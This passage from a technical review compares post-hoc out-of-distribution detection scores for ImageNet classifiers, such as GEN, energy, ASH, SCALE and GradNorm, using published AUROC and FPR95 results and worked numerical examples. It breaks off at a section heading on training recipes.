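| OpenImage-O | 88.94 / 37.44 | 89.17 / 37.88 | 89.06 / 38.07 | 89.11 / 35.10 |
| Average | 84.62 / 49.06 | 84.33 / 50.05 | 84.03 / 50.46 | 84.65 / 47.60 |

Of the seven scores compared (LogitGap, MSP, MaxLogit, energy, KL Matching, ODIN and GradNorm), LogitGap has the best average AUROC and FPR95. Its average AUROC is only 0.03 points higher than MSP's, and its average FPR95 is 1.5 points lower. MSP is better than LogitGap on both measures on SSB-hard, and MaxLogit and energy both beat LogitGap on textures.

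This comparison omits GEN, the score most similar to LogitGap among those that need only probabilities. Liang and colleagues included GEN in two smaller tests. With a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 34.91% for LogitGap and 41.04% for GEN, but their AUROCs differed by only 0.3 points. On a sound-recognition task with 25 known classes, the FPR95 was 17.50% for LogitGap and 24.10% for GEN. We can't infer much from either result about how the scores compare on 1,000 image classes, for which Liu and colleagues chose GEN's settings.

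### Energy from the largest logits only

Leaving out the low logits usually helps the energy score too, because a strong response to one class then has a much larger effect. If 999 classes have a logit of zero, those classes alone give an energy score of log 999, or 6.91. Raising the remaining logit from 3 to 7 increases the score only from 6.93 to 7.65. If the sum includes only the ten largest logits, the same change increases the score from 3.37 to 7.01.

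The table gives results from the GEN supplement by Liu and colleagues for the largest logit alone and for all 1,000 logits. Each entry shows AUROC/FPR95, averaged over four OOD sets.

| Classifier | Largest logit only (MaxLogit) | All 1,000 logits (energy) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.44 / 80.19 | 77.44 / 81.80 |
| DeiT | 76.77 / 64.37 | 72.81 / 69.88 |
| RepVGG | 77.47 / 73.55 | 76.29 / 79.11 |
| ResNet-50-D | 75.47 / 69.28 | 71.25 / 78.01 |
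| Swin | 88.42 / 35.34 | 87.81 / 34.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.56 / 24.34 | 94.89 / 22.54 |

ViT-B/16 is the only classifier on which using all 1,000 logits improves both measures, although it also slightly lowers FPR95 on Swin.

The low logits can be useful on other networks too. Shijo and colleagues tested each ranked logit, such as the 190th largest, as a score on its own. On each of their eight networks, at least one lower-ranked logit detected OOD images as well as the largest did, but its rank varied between networks. Their method selects the useful ranks for each network and combines them with MaxLogit, which lowered the average FPR95 by 6.73% compared with MaxLogit alone. Selecting the ranks requires a sample of 100,000 training images, so someone who has only the classifier must use a fixed cutoff instead.

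## Do activations and gradients help when no training data is available?

On a standard ResNet-50, scores that use the features detect OOD images far better than MSP or energy, even without training images. On several transformers, some of the same scores rank most OOD images above ID images.

### ReAct and ReAct*

ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li proposed in 2021, rests on the observation that OOD images often produce a few abnormally high features. It replaces every feature above a limit b with b:

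h̃_i = min(h_i, b)

ReAct clips the features at an upper limit, and the last layer computes new logits from the clipped features, usually for an energy score. The limit is a high percentile of the feature values across all the training images, so ReAct needs training data.

Liu and colleagues also tested ReAct*, a variant of ReAct that needs no training data. It uses the same formula but computes the limit from the current image's features. They set the limit at the 99.95th percentile, so in a vector of 2,048 features, about one exceeds it. ReAct* therefore lowers the largest feature to roughly the value of the second largest.

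Suppose an ID image has the features 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an OOD image has 9, 8, 1, 0 and 0. One class has a weight of 1 for every feature, so its logit is the sum of an image's features, and the other logits are low enough to ignore.

| | ID features | ID logit | OOD features | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 9, 8, 1, 0, 0 | 18 |
| ReAct, limit of 6 from training images | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 6, 6, 1, 0, 0 | 13 |
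| ReAct*, limit at the second-largest feature | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 14 | 8, 8, 1, 0, 0 | 17 |

ReAct leaves the ID image unchanged and clips both abnormal features of the OOD image, which corrects the ranking. ReAct* lowers both logits by 1, so the ranking stays wrong. We can tell that 8 is an unusually high value from the training images, but not from a single image.

ReAct* also does little on real classifiers. Adding it to GEN raised the average AUROC over six classifiers from 85.74% to 86.04% and changed FPR95 by no more than 0.01 points. Most of the AUROC gain came from RepVGG, which improved by 1.55 points, while the other five changed by between −0.01 and +0.22. With the original ReAct, GEN's average AUROC was 87.25%.

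However, a limit computed from training data doesn't always help. The original ReAct, combined with the energy score, raised the average AUROC on ResNet-50-D from 71.25% to 77.68% but lowered it on RepVGG from 76.29% to 65.42%.

### ASH

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced ASH, short for activation shaping, in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It sets all of an image's features below a chosen percentile to zero, and the percentile comes from that image alone. The three main versions differ in how they treat the features that remain:

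- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B gives them all the same value, so that together they add up to the original total.
- ASH-S multiplies them by exp(S1/S2), where S1 is the sum of all the features before pruning and S2 is the sum of those that remain.

The argument for pruning is that the largest features contain most of the information the classifier needs. The classifier still labelled 74.98% of ImageNet images correctly when ASH-P or ASH-S set 90% of the features to zero. An operator can avoid this small loss of accuracy by taking the label from the original logits and using the modified logits only for detection.

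*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping* also tested an extreme version that replaces the remaining features with random numbers between 0 and 10. With 65% of the features pruned, it had an AUROC of 90.80% and an FPR95 of 45.37%, better than plain energy. We can therefore tell a good deal about whether an image is familiar from which features are largest, even without their exact values.

### SCALE and LTS

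Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* that pruning alone lowers AUROC steadily as the share of pruned features rises. Their method, SCALE, drops the pruning but still multiplies every feature by exp(S1/S2), where S2 is again the sum of the largest features.

The factor is large when an image's total is spread over many features and small when a few features dominate. In the five-feature example, with the two largest features in S2, S1/S2 is 15/9 for the ID image and 18/17 for the OOD image, which gives factors of 5.29 and 2.88 respectively.

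| | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 18 |
| ASH-P | 9 | 17 |
| ASH-S | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| SCALE | 79.4 | 51.9 |

Pruning alone widens the OOD image's lead over the ID image because it removes the smaller features that favour the ID image. ASH-S almost offsets this increase, and SCALE correctly ranks the ID image above the OOD image.

The example exaggerates the harm from pruning. On ResNet-50, ASH-P has a higher AUROC than plain energy (89.04% against 87.05%), which is hard to reconcile with the steady decline that Xu and colleagues report.

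Djurisic and colleagues proposed a closely related method, LTS (logit scaling), which multiplies the logits by (S1/S2)² and leaves the features unchanged. This is equivalent to temperature scaling with a separate temperature, (S2/S1)², for each image. In the example, the logits become 41.7 and 20.2.

### Results on ResNet-50

In the papers that introduced them, ASH-S had an average FPR95 of 22.80% and SCALE 20.05%, against 57.47% for energy and 64.76% for MSP. These results are for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, with iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as OOD images. The gains were much smaller on the near-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, where AUROC was 81.36% for SCALE, 79.63% for ASH-S and 76.02% for MSP. Even SCALE had an FPR95 of 59.76% on these sets. On the far-OOD sets, SCALE and ASH-S both had AUROCs of about 96.5%, against 85.23% for MSP.

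Krumpl and colleagues reran SCALE and ASH in 2026 on their 56 ResNet-50 classifiers. Of the 21 detectors they ranked by AUROC on each classifier, SCALE had the best average rank, 5.15, and ASH was among the top five. Results for both methods varied widely with the training recipe and were best or nearly best with the original recipe.

### Negative features

The next table gives average AUROCs, in percent, from the comparison by Djurisic and colleagues on the same four OOD sets. They took the ResNet-50 figures for ASH and SCALE from the earlier papers.

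| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-S | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.82 | 83.12 | 81.75 | 83.75 | 81.38 |
| Energy | 87.05 | 74.31 | 74.65 | 77.65 | 64.87 |
| ASH-P | 89.04 | 20.30 | 18.37 | 19.21 | 20.59 |
| ASH-S | 95.12 | 16.47 | 16.72 | 14.98 | 17.75 |
| SCALE | 95.71 | 64.08 | 49.25 | 52.21 | 68.75 |
| LTS | 95.77 | 83.12 | 75.33 | 84.87 | 78.57 |

An AUROC of 16% means that the score misorders 84% of pairs of one in-distribution image and one OOD image. Reversing its sign would make it a fairly good detector, but someone without OOD images cannot tell that the sign is wrong.

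A likely cause is that ASH deletes the lowest features, which in these transformers are strongly negative and can be as informative as strongly positive ones. The features of a ResNet-50 are never below zero, so its lowest features are close to zero and contribute little to any logit. ASH-P only prunes, and its AUROC is already about 20%, so pruning alone is enough to cause the failure.

SCALE keeps every feature, but negative values distort its scaling factor. For the features 5, 4, −3, −2 and −1, the sum of all features (S1) is 3, while the sum of the two largest (S2) is 9, so their ratio no longer measures how much the largest features dominate.

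LTS sets negative features to zero before computing the ratio, and Djurisic and colleagues found that this improved detection. This step may explain much of LTS's lead over SCALE on the transformers, although the two methods also use different factors. But LTS clearly beats MSP on only one of the four transformers, Swin-S.

These results may also depend on the particular weights. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, energy had an AUROC of 94.89% on another ViT-B/16, though two of the four OOD sets were different.

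### Choosing the percentile

ASH, SCALE and LTS all need a setting for how many features count as the largest. For ASH and SCALE, Krumpl and colleagues tried seven percentiles from 65 to 95 and, following the OpenOOD protocol, chose one for each classifier using held-out images that included OOD ones. They tuned the setting because published defaults usually suit the original training recipe, so fixed defaults would have put classifiers trained differently at a disadvantage.

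The formulas therefore need no OOD images, but their good results partly depend on such images. Someone with only the classifier has to rely on a published setting and may get worse detection than the rankings suggest. For LTS, Djurisic and colleagues recommend using the top 5% of features, which worked well on all five architectures they tried. They chose that value from results on the same four OOD sets they use to report performance, so their results also depend on OOD images, though less.

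### RankFeat

RankFeat, by Song, Sebe and Wang (2022), works on the activations of an earlier layer. In a convolutional network these form a matrix o, with one row per channel (one kind of detected pattern) and one column per position in the image. Any such matrix is a sum of simple components, each a single pattern of rows multiplied by a single pattern of columns. The singular value s of a component measures its strength. RankFeat subtracts the strongest component,

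õ = o − s₁u₁v₁ᵀ

then runs the rest of the network on õ and computes the energy score.

For example, the matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) has singular values of 8 and 2. Its strongest component has the value 4 in every cell. Subtracting it removes what the two channels and positions have in common and leaves only their differences, as the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Liu and colleagues summarise the reasoning as follows. The largest singular value tends to be larger for OOD images, so removing the component should lower their energy scores more. This tendency was observed in the networks tested, and the formula does not guarantee it for another classifier. The subtraction can also create negative values, as in the example, and later layers may never have received such values during training.

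It is unclear how well RankFeat works here. Liu and colleagues list it in their overview of methods but report no results for it, and Krumpl and colleagues did not include it among the 21 detectors they tested.

### GradNorm

GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li proposed in 2021, starts from a loss that would push the classifier towards equal probability for every class:

L = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c

The gradient of this loss with respect to the logit z_c is p_c − 1/C. With respect to the weight that connects feature i to class c, it is (p_c − 1/C) · h_i. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all these weight gradients, and the sum splits into two factors:

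S(x) = Σ_c |p_c − 1/C| · Σ_i |h_i|

One factor is the distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution, and the other is the norm of the feature vector. Multiplying them is meant to combine evidence from the probabilities and the features, on the assumption that ID images have both confident predictions and large feature norms.

The distance can't exceed 2, so a large difference in feature norms can outweigh it. For example, an ID image with a distance of 1.8 and a norm of 400 scores 720, while an OOD image with a distance of 1.0 and a norm of 800 scores 800.

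Liu and colleagues measured the following average AUROCs over four OOD sets, in percent.

| Classifier | GradNorm | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.32 | 89.33 |
| BiT | 73.42 | 76.97 |
| RepVGG | 52.98 | 78.02 |
| ResNet-50-D | 44.04 | 77.99 |
| Swin | 41.68 | 87.58 |
| DeiT | 32.05 | 79.44 |

GradNorm has a better FPR95 than MSP on BiT (71.33% against 78.69%). But on ResNet-50-D, Swin and DeiT its AUROC is below 50%, so it ranks more than half of the pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order.

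### Why GradNorm ranks images backwards

Liu and colleagues tested the two factors separately on BiT and Swin. All values are AUROCs in percent.

| | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, feature norm | 74.67 | 74.30 | 53.97 | 50.54 |
| BiT, distance from uniform | 86.66 | 81.27 | 82.51 | 65.64 |
| BiT, GradNorm | 86.13 | 83.12 | 70.68 | 53.73 |
| Swin, feature norm | 4.05 | 15.65 | 11.32 | 22.55 |
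| Swin, distance from uniform | 94.64 | 86.33 | 92.45 | 82.91 |
| Swin, GradNorm | 33.79 | 37.12 | 45.52 | 50.27 |

On Swin, OOD images almost always have larger feature norms than in-distribution images, the opposite of what GradNorm assumes. The softmax output's distance from uniform separates the two groups well on its own, but multiplying it by the feature norm, as GradNorm does, makes the separation worse.

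Liu and colleagues' temperature test, whose results match Swin, supports this explanation. At T = 0.2, GradNorm's AUROC fell to 13.47%, close to the feature norm's own average of 13.39%. A low temperature brings nearly every prediction close to certainty, so the distance is almost 2 for every image and only the norm separates them.

The paper doesn't report results for the separate factors on DeiT, but other results on that network help explain why GradNorm does badly there. GradNorm can misrank a pair of images only if at least one of its factors does, and it misranks about 68% of pairs on DeiT. The distance from uniform probably misranks about 20%, since MSP and the Shannon entropy have AUROCs of about 80%. If so, the norm misranks at least 48% of pairs, so it is about chance at best and, judging by Swin, may be far worse.

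Softened training targets might explain why the norms reverse. With an ordinary target of 1 for the true class, widening the gap between its logit and the others always lowers the loss, and larger features are one way to widen it. With 1,000 classes and label smoothing at the common setting of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the true class's logit is about 9.1 above the others, and a larger gap raises the loss. Beyond that point, training no longer favors larger features for training images, but it doesn't limit the features of OOD images in the same way. DeiT's recipe is consistent with this explanation because it uses label smoothing and blended images.

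Liu and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Their closest experiment compared two sets of weights for the same BiT architecture, the official weights and a set fine-tuned by GradNorm's developers. GradNorm's average AUROC was 73.42% with the official weights and 75.44% with the fine-tuned ones. Training therefore affects the result even when the architecture stays the same, but this difference is much smaller than the 41-point gap between BiT and DeiT. A direct test would train one architecture with and without softened targets and compare the feature norms of ID and OOD images.

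## How do the scores rank across standard architectures?

Liu and colleagues tested GEN and competing scores on published weights for three convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50-D) and three transformers (DeiT, Swin and ViT-B/16). The ID images were the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The OOD images came from OpenImage-O (17,632 hand-selected photographs of many kinds), iNaturalist (10,000), Textures (5,160) and ImageNet-O (2,000).

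The table gives AUROC before the slash and FPR95 after it, both in percent. The averages weight each OOD set equally, so one ImageNet-O image counts as much as almost nine OpenImage-O images.

| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | Shannon entropy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 76.97 / 78.69 | 78.44 / 80.19 | 77.44 / 81.80 | 78.61 / 80.94 | 80.00 / 81.00 |
| RepVGG | 78.02 / 70.83 | 77.47 / 73.55 | 76.29 / 79.11 | 79.01 / 71.81 | 81.33 / 66.00 |
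| ResNet-50-D | 77.99 / 68.10 | 75.47 / 69.28 | 71.25 / 78.01 | 78.82 / 66.41 | 82.75 / 62.08 |
| DeiT | 79.44 / 66.22 | 76.77 / 64.37 | 72.81 / 69.88 | 80.61 / 61.78 | 84.61 / 59.68 |
| Swin | 87.58 / 43.36 | 88.42 / 35.34 | 87.81 / 34.96 | 89.60 / 34.40 | 91.46 / 32.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.33 / 41.89 | 94.56 / 24.34 | 94.89 / 22.54 | 91.91 / 30.41 | 94.31 / 26.14 |
| Average | 81.55 / 61.51 | 81.85 / 57.85 | 80.08 / 61.05 | 83.09 / 57.63 | 85.74 / 54.53 |

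GEN has the best AUROC on every classifier except ViT, and the best FPR95 on every classifier except ViT and BiT. Among these five scores, Shannon entropy comes second in AUROC wherever GEN comes first. ODIN averages an AUROC of 81.98% and an FPR95 of 57.44%.

The order of the weaker scores depends on which classifiers are averaged. MaxLogit is slightly ahead of MSP over all six, but without ViT it falls behind, with 79.31% against MSP's 80.00%.

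The choice of classifier matters more than the choice of score. MSP on ViT has a higher AUROC than GEN on any of the first four classifiers in the table.

### The paper's claims and its tables

The abstract of the GEN paper reports an average AUROC improvement of at least 3.5% over other post-hoc methods. This is correct for ODIN, which GEN beats by 3.76 points and which is its closest rival apart from Shannon entropy. But Liu and colleagues also include Shannon entropy as a post-hoc score in their comparison, and GEN beats it by only 2.65 points. Shannon entropy needs the same access as GEN and has no exponent to choose, so it's the most important comparison for someone who receives only probabilities.

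They also write that GEN has the best AUROC on each architecture, but on ViT, energy (94.89%), ODIN (94.57%) and MaxLogit (94.56%) all beat GEN (94.31%). The margins are small in AUROC but larger in FPR95, where energy accepts 22.54% of OOD images and GEN accepts 26.14%.

On BiT, GEN's lead in average AUROC comes only from ImageNet-O. Over the other three datasets, GEN averages 84.64%, Shannon entropy 84.67% and ODIN 84.66%. The paper claims that GEN also has the highest AUROC on iNaturalist, but Shannon entropy is 0.06 points higher there.

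GEN's FPR95 on BiT is also 2.3 points worse than MSP's. Liu and colleagues mention that GradNorm has a lower FPR95 than GEN on this classifier, but not that MSP does. GEN's FPR95 is also worse than MSP's on the second set of BiT weights they tested, which GradNorm's developers fine-tuned. On those weights, averaged over the four OOD sets, GEN has an AUROC of 77.87% against 75.04% for MSP, but an FPR95 of 83.85% against 80.92%. So GEN separates ID from OOD images better than MSP overall, but does worse at the low threshold needed to keep 95% of ID images.

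Like GEN, MaxLogit, energy and Shannon entropy have a worse FPR95 than MSP on the official BiT weights. One possible reason is that BiT spreads its probability widely on some ID images, which would lower their scores on any measure that depends on more than the top class. Liu and colleagues didn't examine which ID images set the threshold.

The supplement has two misprints in the row that averages Shannon entropy over the six classifiers. It lists an AUROC of 81.98% on OpenImage-O, but the six values average 87.93%, which puts Shannon entropy second to GEN rather than last among the five scores. It also lists an FPR95 of 70.71% on ImageNet-O, but the six values average 77.71%, so Shannon entropy is not the best score there, as the misprint suggests. The overall averages of 83.09% and 57.63% match the corrected values, so the errors affect only those two entries.

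The main paper and the supplement also report different results for ReAct. Its average AUROC on BiT is 83.66% in one and 79.77% in the other, and on Swin it is 90.16% and 88.33%. A different clipping percentile could explain this. Their results for MSP, MaxLogit, energy, Shannon entropy and GEN agree.

### GEN on far-OOD images

OpenOOD v1.5 also uses OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures as its three far-OOD sets but doesn't include ImageNet-O, so averaging those three separately gives a far-OOD result for GEN. The supplement adds results on scenes from SUN and Places but omits Shannon entropy. All values are averages over the six classifiers.

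| | Three far-OOD sets | ImageNet-O | SUN and Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.55 / 54.36 | 66.56 / 82.97 | 83.08 / 66.93 |
| MaxLogit | 86.22 / 51.64 | 68.77 / 76.47 | 80.67 / 64.86 |
| Energy | 83.77 / 56.74 | 69.01 / 73.99 | 78.11 / 67.93 |
| Shannon entropy | 87.79 / 50.93 | 68.99 / 77.71 | not given |
| GEN | 89.76 / 46.76 | 73.69 / 77.83 | 83.89 / 63.66 |

On the far-OOD sets, GEN beats Shannon entropy by 2.0 points in AUROC and 4.2 points in FPR95. It has the best AUROC and FPR95 on all three sets with RepVGG, ResNet-50-D, DeiT and Swin, but not with BiT or ViT.

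SUN and Places are a better check on GEN's settings, because Liu and colleagues fixed γ and M before testing on these two datasets. GEN still comes first, but its AUROC is only 0.8 points above MSP's, compared with 4.2 on the original four datasets. If Shannon entropy kept its 1.5-point lead over MSP from those four, it would beat GEN on SUN and Places.

The lead may be smaller partly because some scene photographs contain objects from ImageNet's classes. But energy is five points worse than MSP on these sets, so they still distinguish between the scores to some extent.

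### GEN on near-OOD images

There is less evidence on near-OOD images, whose classes closely resemble known ones. ImageNet-O is the hardest of the four original sets. GEN has the best average AUROC on it by 4.7 points, but energy has a lower FPR95 than GEN on all six classifiers. On BiT, all five scores do slightly worse than a random score, accepting more than 95% of ImageNet-O images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

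ImageNet-O also favours GEN over MSP because it consists of images on which a ResNet-50 had a high MSP. On the closely related ResNet-50-D, GEN beats MSP by 8.1 points on ImageNet-O and by 3.6 on the far-OOD sets. ImageNet-O is only a rough stand-in for near-OOD, because while some of its images are close to an ImageNet class, as a T-Rex is to the triceratops class, others, such as those of the sun's photosphere, aren't close to any.

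The six sets that Liu and colleagues used do not include SSB-hard or NINCO, the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5. LogitGap ranks images in much the same way as GEN, so its results offer some indirect evidence. On a ResNet-50, its AUROC was lower than MSP's on SSB-hard and only 0.2 points higher on NINCO. GEN's far-OOD lead may therefore almost disappear on near-OOD images.

The best score can also vary between near-OOD classes on the same classifier. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, lists results by class for a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. The results are the percentages of OOD images that each score accepted as in-distribution.

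| OOD class | ViT-B, MSP | ViT-B, energy | ConvNeXt-B, MSP | ConvNeXt-B, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracal (a wild cat) | 79.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Two-toed amphiuma (an eel-like salamander) | 75.6 | 91.5 | 79.5 | 91.5 |
| Galápagos fur seal | 100.0 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 81.3 |

On both networks, Energy does better than MSP on caracals and fur seals but much worse on amphiumas, so a benchmark with more salamanders and fewer cats could reverse the ranking. With the ViT-B, neither score is much use on any of the three classes, because both accept at least 73% of the images.

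### ResNet-50 in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues provide an independent ranking on an ordinary ResNet-50, but it omits GEN and Shannon entropy. The table gives AUROC in percent for the scores that need no training statistics.

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| MaxLogit | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 89.47 |
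| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 |
| RankFeat | 50.99 | 53.93 |

RankFeat does little better than chance here. ASH outperforms even the post-hoc methods that use training statistics. But Zhang and colleagues tuned it on OOD images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD sources, though the tuning images came from different classes. They also found ASH far slower than MSP or MaxLogit.

The scores span 3.4 points on near-OOD images (ODIN to ASH) and 10.5 points on far-OOD images (MSP to ASH). Changing the score therefore helps much less when the unknown classes resemble known ones.

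GradNorm ranks OOD images above ID images on several networks in the GEN paper, including ResNet-50-D, but on this ResNet-50 only ASH does better on far-OOD images. The order of MSP relative to MaxLogit and energy also reverses between the two networks. The next table compares average AUROCs on the same three far-OOD sources.

| | ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50-D, Liu and colleagues |
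|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.23 | 85.28 |
| MaxLogit | 89.57 | 82.49 |
| Energy | 89.47 | 77.00 |
| GEN | not tested | 88.92 |

MSP does equally well on ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-D, but energy is 12 points worse on ResNet-50-D. GEN's large lead over the logit scores on ResNet-50-D is partly due to their poor results there. MaxLogit has a slightly higher AUROC on the ordinary ResNet-50 than GEN has on ResNet-50-D, so GEN's advantage over MaxLogit may not carry over to that network. ResNet-50-D changes a few layers of the original design. Its weights are also more accurate (80.52% against 76.18%), which suggests that its developers trained it differently.

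Zhang and colleagues ran a second test in which the ID images also included corrupted images of known classes, images of those classes in other styles such as drawings, and a newly collected ImageNet test set. MSP's AUROC fell to 60.79% on near-OOD images and 72.32% on far-OOD images. GradNorm scored 62.70% and 83.49%, so it overtook MSP on near-OOD images. The ranking on clean validation photographs may therefore not hold for an operator whose ID images vary more.

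Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers, ViT-B/16 and the small Swin variant Swin-T. Both were more accurate than the ResNet-50, at 81.14% and 81.59%, but detected OOD images no better overall. ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on the ResNet-50, got much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance improved. The team suspects that most scores suit convolutional networks because researchers developed the scores on those networks.

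### Tests on 525 classifiers

Six classifiers are too few to tell an architecture's effect from the effect of a particular set of weights. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers from two public collections. They built a separate test for each combination of classifier and score:

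1. Take classes from ImageNet-21K that are not among the 1,000, and remove any that overlap with a known class. "Bear" goes because it includes the known class "brown bear", and "pool table" because photographs of one usually show the known class "pool ball".
2. For each remaining class, compute the average score of 150 images. A high average means the class is hard to detect.
3. Sort the classes from easy to hard and form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
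4. Choose 11 groups from the easiest to the hardest, and measure AUROC on 50 new images per class.

Level 5 therefore has median difficulty for that classifier and score. This avoids ImageNet-O's bias towards images that fool the ResNet-50 used to select them. All the other classifiers did better on ImageNet-O than that ResNet-50. However, the classes at a given level may differ between scores or classifiers, so their AUROCs may not be measured on the same images.

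Negated Shannon entropy beat MSP on most of the classifiers in the study and on all six in the GEN paper. MaxLogit, which scores an image by its largest logit, did worse than MSP on most classifiers but considerably better on some, especially vision transformers. The best combination in the study was MaxLogit on ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer with 384-pixel inputs, where it improved on MSP by 10.6%. Similarly, in the GEN paper, MaxLogit trails MSP on RepVGG, ResNet-50-D and DeiT but beats it by five points on ViT.

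Galil and colleagues found that ODIN helped most classifiers but harmed others. The benefit could also depend on difficulty: on ViT-L/32-384, ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% at the easiest level and 9% at the hardest. They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an image through the network 30 times with random units switched off and takes the entropy of the averaged probabilities. It was only slightly better than the entropy from a single ordinary run, so most of its advantage over MSP came from using entropy.

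The study predates GEN and doesn't include energy. Its results support entropy as a general replacement for MSP, but they don't show whether GEN's small exponent and truncation help beyond six classifiers.

Some OOD classes were hard for nearly every network. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that mainly lacks the viceroy's black line across the hindwing. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance for all classifiers. Most other classes were hard for some networks and easy for others.

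### Why do ViT and Swin do so well?

In the GEN paper, ViT and Swin get the best results of the six classifiers with MSP, MaxLogit, energy, Shannon entropy and GEN. They are also the most accurate, at 85.43% and 85.27%, while the other four are between 80.52% and 81.98%. Galil and colleagues found that accuracy was the best single predictor of detection performance, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of their classifiers.

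GEN's AUROC is 94.31% on ViT-B/16 and 84.61% on DeiT, though both are transformers with 768 features and about 86 million parameters, so being a transformer can't explain the results. Image size doesn't seem to be the main cause either. ViT's images were 384 pixels wide and DeiT's were 224, but GEN's AUROC is worst on BiT, whose images were 480 pixels wide.

Another candidate is pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes. Developers train a network on all of them, then replace the last layer and continue training on the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. Liu and colleagues don't state which of their checkpoints had this pretraining, but the accuracies suggest that ViT and Swin did. The ViT-B/16 that Zhang and colleagues used, trained only on ImageNet-1K, is more than four points less accurate than Liu and colleagues' ViT, although its smaller input size may account for some of the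 difference.

Such a network has probably trained on some of the supposedly unknown classes, with their correct labels, because ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and the classes Galil and colleagues used all come from the larger collection. A network that has learned to tell a T-Rex from a triceratops may keep some of that ability after its developers replace the last layer.

The results on individual OOD sets fit this explanation. The table compares GEN's average AUROC on ViT and Swin with its average on the other four classifiers.

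| OOD images | ViT and Swin | Other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 95.65 | 86.92 | 8.7 |
| Textures | 90.89 | 83.85 | 7.0 |
| iNaturalist | 97.94 | 90.94 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet-O | 87.06 | 67.00 | 20.1 |

The difference is more than twice as large on ImageNet-O, the only one of the four sets taken directly from the larger collection. That isn't proof, because ImageNet-O is also the hardest set and leaves the most room for improvement. The other sets may also contain some of the pretraining classes.

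Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in pretraining. ImageNet-21K pretraining improved detection, and at the easier levels it helped more than knowledge distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs. The OOD classes came from ImageNet-21K, so the improvement may come from better general features, from pretraining on the test classes, or both.

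Pretraining on more images is neither necessary nor sufficient for good detection. Galil and colleagues name four training recipes whose vision transformers beat every other kind of network, and one of these, published by Chen and colleagues in 2022, used no pretraining. Other recipes gave ordinary results even with a similar amount of data. These included DeiT's recipe and the one used for the public collection from which Zhang and colleagues took their transformers, which may explain why one paper found a large advantage for ViT and another found none.

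Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a very large image collection. With an added linear layer trained on ImageNet, it detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than a supervised transformer of the same size. Wider pretraining can therefore help even without labels for the unknown classes, though the pretraining images may have included those classes.

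The benefit is real for someone choosing a classifier, as long as the unknown images resemble something in the pretraining data. The published AUROCs are a less reliable guide to the detection of classes the network has never seen, such as a product newer than that data.

Knowing how a network was pretrained also isn't enough to choose a score. ViT and Swin probably had the same kind of pretraining, but energy beats GEN on ViT, while GEN beats energy by 3.7 points on Swin.

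### Predicting the best score from the classifier

Without OOD images, an operator can't measure which score suits a classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the suitable score from the arrangement of the classifier's penultimate features. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class tend to bunch tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and each class's row of weights points towards that class's mean. Researchers call this neural collapse, and its degree varies between networks.

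Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured it with eight quantities and found that networks with similar values tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. They then trained a model on VGG-13 networks to predict a shortlist of good scores from the eight quantities, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. Compared with using any single score for every network, using the best score on the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best score overall by 55 to 80%.

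That comparison makes the shortlist look better than it is, because it counts only the best score on the list, and the operator still has to guess which one that is. The main experiments also used much smaller label sets than ImageNet's. The prediction model used all eight quantities, most of which require training images. Three can be computed from the weights alone, because they describe only the lengths and angles of the rows of W.

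## Does the way a classifier was trained change the ranking?

Training can reverse the ranking of two scores on the same architecture. Krumpl and colleagues tested ReAct, which clips unusually high features, and MaxLogit on ResNet-50 classifiers, with iNaturalist photographs as the OOD images. With the original training recipe, ReAct had an FPR95 of 16.75% and MaxLogit 30.62%. With a newer recipe that raises accuracy by almost five points, ReAct had 88.55% and MaxLogit 77.52%. A random score has an FPR95 of 95%, so ReAct was not much better than chance with the newer recipe.

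### 56 recipes for one architecture

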